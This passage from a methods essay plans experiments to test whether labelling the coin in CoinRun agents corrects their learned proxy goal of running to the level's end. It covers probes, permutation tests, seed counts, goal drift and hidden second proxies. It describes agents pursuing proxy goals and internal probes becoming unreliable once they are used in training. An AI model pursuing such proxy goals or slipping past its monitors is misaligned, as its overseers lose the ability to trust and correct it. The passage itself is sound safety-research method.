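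| Any extra task or extra frames would have the same effect | High only with the coin head, or also with unlabelled frames | No consistent prediction | Equally high with shuffled labels or unlabelled frames |

If Trinh and colleagues are right that reward-only agents don't represent the coin, the probe should find little in them. The end head should leave the coin rate unchanged or lower it, because it strengthens the proxy. If the end head raised the coin rate as much as the coin head did, the benefit could not come from labelling the coin.

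### When the coin becomes readable but behaviour stays the same

Suppose the probe finds the coin almost perfectly in the coin-head agents and barely at all in the reward-only agents, but both groups collect coins in 35% of competent runs. The label has then changed what the encoder represents, but the agent still runs to the end. Reporting only the probe results would make this look like a success.

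This could happen in at least two ways. The action head may have learned to go to the end before the coin became readable, and because the agent was already getting full reward, training would not have changed that. Or the encoder may represent the coin accurately but weakly. A linear probe can multiply a faint signal by a large weight, so its accuracy is a poor measure of the signal's strength. In the two-feature example, the ordinary label head reached zero error with a coin strength of only 1.27, compared with 3 for the wall.

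A better measure of strength would compare how far the activations move when only the coin changes sides and when only the end wall does:

r = average ‖change in h from moving the coin‖ / average ‖change in h from moving the wall‖

In the two-feature example, r is a₁/a₂, and the agent prefers the coin when r is above 1. A deep network's preference may switch at a different value, but r should still be higher in the agents that choose the coin.

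The designer can tell the two explanations apart by freezing the encoder, resetting the action head and retraining it on ordinary levels. If the coin rate rises, the original head had probably settled too early. If it doesn't, the designer can retrain the head on 50, 200 and 1,000 rewarded levels with moved coins, and do the same for the reward-only agents. If the supervised agents need far fewer of these levels than the reward-only agents, their goal would be easier to correct, even though the label did not correct it.

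A probe can read information from a language model's activations even when editing that information has no measurable effect. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a linear probe to predict from a small model's activations whether its answer to an arithmetic puzzle would be correct. The probe ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 98% of the time, but adding the probe's direction to the activations changed accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. The experiment used only 97 partial answers, and the edit came after the model had finished its reasoning, when strengthening the signal of correctness was unlikely to fix the arithmetic. The coin's position is easier to test, because the agent can act on it at the next step.

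Representations and performance can also change together without either showing what the agent's goal is. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well a robot controller's activations matched the written instructions during ordinary fine-tuning. Across six checkpoints, the closeness of this match had a rank correlation of 0.943 with success in unfamiliar settings, while success in familiar ones rose almost steadily.

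With six checkpoints, 0.943 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent checkpoints. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders agree at least that well, but the checkpoints aren't independent because they came from one training run. Xu and colleagues then added a loss that pulled the activations towards the instructions. On one simulated benchmark, average success rose from 36.1% to 43.8% over three seeds. This is better evidence that the loss helped, but the robot could have become more skilful without its goal changing.

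### Why a trained label is no longer independent evidence

In an agent trained by reward alone, a successful probe is informative because nothing required the network to make the coin readable. In a coin-head agent, the auxiliary loss required exactly that. Suppose the probe would succeed in 98% of supervised agents whose goal had changed and in 98% of those whose goal had not. Seeing it succeed multiplies the odds that the goal changed by

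0.98 / 0.98 = 1

and so leaves them where they were.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) and Yeung and Ramaswamy found that an internal detector can become unreliable once it is used in training.

A fresh probe does not rely on the old label head's weights, but training has made the coin's position easy for any linear probe to read from the supervised layer. The designer can get more independent evidence by giving the action head a hidden layer and probing there, since the auxiliary loss never trains that layer directly. Even an untrained layer would pass on some information about the coin, so the result needs to be compared with a baseline in which the action head has random weights.

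Measuring something other than the training target also helps. Xu and colleagues used one text encoder to diagnose ordinary fine-tuning and a different one to supply the targets for their new loss. In CoinRun, the designer could train the head on distances and test whether the agent distinguishes a reachable coin from one behind a wall. The agent's choices and the results of the intervention are stronger evidence, though, because training can lower the label loss without changing either.

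### Counting training runs instead of episodes

Agents trained in the same way can differ, so the designer should compare training runs rather than episodes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about a language-model experiment, where 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds".

In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), networks trained with different seeds had similar training loss and accuracy on familiar data but followed different rules on unfamiliar data. Some networks kept switching between rules as training continued. The designer should therefore choose several late checkpoints in advance and average the coin rate over them to get one number per run.

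A permutation test can then compare two conditions. With three seeds each, there are six coin rates. If the coin head has no effect, every way of labelling three of the six runs "coin head" is equally likely. The number of ways is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

Only one of them puts the three highest rates in the coin-head group. So even if every coin-head agent beats every reward-only agent, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With five seeds per condition, the count is

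(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 252

and the smallest p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

Matched seeds also allow a paired test, which uses the difference within each pair of runs. Without an effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so three pairs have 2³ = 8 equally likely patterns of signs. Pairing may reduce noise, but it makes the smallest possible p-value larger.

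| Seeds per condition | Smallest one-sided p-value, unpaired | Smallest one-sided p-value, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 4 | 1/70 ≈ 0.014 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
| 5 | 1/252 ≈ 0.004 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |

The designer compares the coin head with four alternatives, which are reward alone, shuffled labels, the end head and unlabelled frames. If the designer claims success only when the coin head beats all four, each comparison can use the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If beating any one of them is enough, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which unpaired tests can reach only with at least five seeds.

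These are the smallest possible p-values, and a modest effect would need many more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives seed counts that match the standard formula

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

Here n is the number of seeds per condition, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the true difference. For a two-sided test at 0.05 with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.85. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain requires 16 seeds per condition, and detecting a 2-point gain requires about 99.

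In the odd-one-out experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 7.6 points. If CoinRun agents varied as much, detecting a 10-point rise in the coin rate would take about 10 seeds per condition. A rise of 63 to 71 points, which explanations achieved for shape and texture, would be obvious with five. This estimate assumes roughly normal scores, and Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that violating a test's assumptions can make its error rates inaccurate. Coin rates could be far from normal if some agents pursue the coin and others ignore it, so the designer should plot every run.

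Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours per run, so six conditions with five seeds each would take about 900 GPU hours, plus the time needed for the extra heads. Some agents may fail to learn the game, so the designer should decide beforehand how well an agent must do on ordinary levels to be included, and report how many runs were excluded from each condition.

### Whether the change survives further training

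A coin-head agent might pursue the coin only while the auxiliary loss keeps the coin's representation strong. To test this, the designer deletes the label head, trains the agent on ordinary levels for another 200 million steps, and repeats all three measurements at fixed intervals. The agents trained on moved-coin levels should get the same further training, since their goal might fade too.

The two-feature example shows how the goal could revert. With a₁ = 6 and a₂ = 3, the action head's weights are w₁ ≈ 0.133 and w₂ ≈ 0.067, and the coin supplies 80% of the output. If the encoder stays fixed, the training error is zero and the weights don't change. But if a₁ falls back to 1 without the label, the output on ordinary levels drops to 0.133 + 0.2 = 0.333, and reward training raises both weights along the line (1, 3) until the output is 1 again. The weights end at 0.2 and about 0.267, so the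 coin supplies 20% of the output and the wall 80%. The agent moves in the correct direction on ordinary levels throughout, so the change doesn't show up in its reward.

Drift of this kind can be severe when the task changes. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studies agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and choose actions from the model's internal state. After training on a second task, performance on the first fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 in three runs. Freezing the action head, the part that chooses actions, did not help. Performance still fell to between 0 and 0.07 because the representation the head relies on had changed. More training on the same CoinRun levels should cause less drift, but freezing the action head would not guarantee that the agent keeps its goal.

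Keeping the label loss on throughout training may hurt performance. *EnvRL* (2026) trained language-model agents with auxiliary tasks about how their environment works. On an online-shopping benchmark, performance was up to 4.2 points lower when the weight of these tasks stayed constant than when it declined. Reducing the weight too quickly at the start also hurt performance. These results concern task success, so a schedule that maximizes reward could still preserve the goal poorly.

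Brown and Young offer the closest evidence that goals can last, although their agents learned both goals from reward. Their model also suggests why. If w is the agent's hidden variables after the first stage and v_g is the value it already places on the second goal g, the second stage changes w to

w + ((1/τ − v_g) / ‖Sᵀg‖²) · Sᵀg

Training therefore changes w only along Sᵀg. When S is diagonal and the two goals share no features, the values from the first stage stay the same. If v_g has already reached 1/τ, training changes nothing, as would be the case for a CoinRun agent that already earns full reward.

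A version of the model fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the choices of two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.264 when the first stage was ignored. But this model holds S fixed, which amounts to assuming that feature strengths don't drift. An auxiliary loss works by changing those strengths, so the model can't predict whether they stay changed after the loss ends.

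Two studies of language models report lasting effects from training that did not supervise representations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data to traits such as honesty and caution. When they later trained the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, it stayed better aligned than a baseline trained with the same amount of computation. They say further work must isolate the cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects of changing a model's pretraining data persisted through later alignment training and harmless fine-tuning. Neither study distinguished an intended goal from a perfectly matched proxy.

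Probing before the extra training may not predict the outcome. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) finds that containing the relevant information is not enough to make two checkpoints respond alike to future training. Two CoinRun agents could encode the coin equally well and still diverge, so the designer has to run the further training to find out.

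### A second proxy

The labelled frames separate the coin from the end wall, but the coin may still coincide with something else, such as the ledges that guided the help-seeking policy of Trinh and colleagues. A label head could also rely partly on ledges. The supervised agent would then collect many more coins on the main test by visiting ledges, but it would only have replaced one proxy with another. Testing the agent on levels with empty ledges and coins on flat ground would reveal this.

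Removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the "Whac-a-Mole" effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that standard tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut and don't establish that it uses the features that matter.

*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) shows how incomplete knowledge can cause this. On synthetic data, penalties on a model's weights reduced its use of a shortcut when the shortcut was correlated only with concepts the designer knew, but failed when it was correlated with unknown concepts. One penalty, which favours fewer features, put all the weight on the shortcut because that single feature could replace two unknown concepts.

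A designer can't list the proxies that nobody has thought of, but can ask someone else to build the final test. That person would see the game and the intended goal, but not the labelled frames or earlier results. They might offer the agent a red coin and a yellow gem, hide the coin behind an obstacle, or add a second collectable object that earns nothing. The coin must be reachable in every level, and agents trained on a wide variety of moved-coin levels should be able to collect it, so that failures don't simply reflect a lack of skill. The designer should run this test once, on every condition and every seed, after settling all the training choices.
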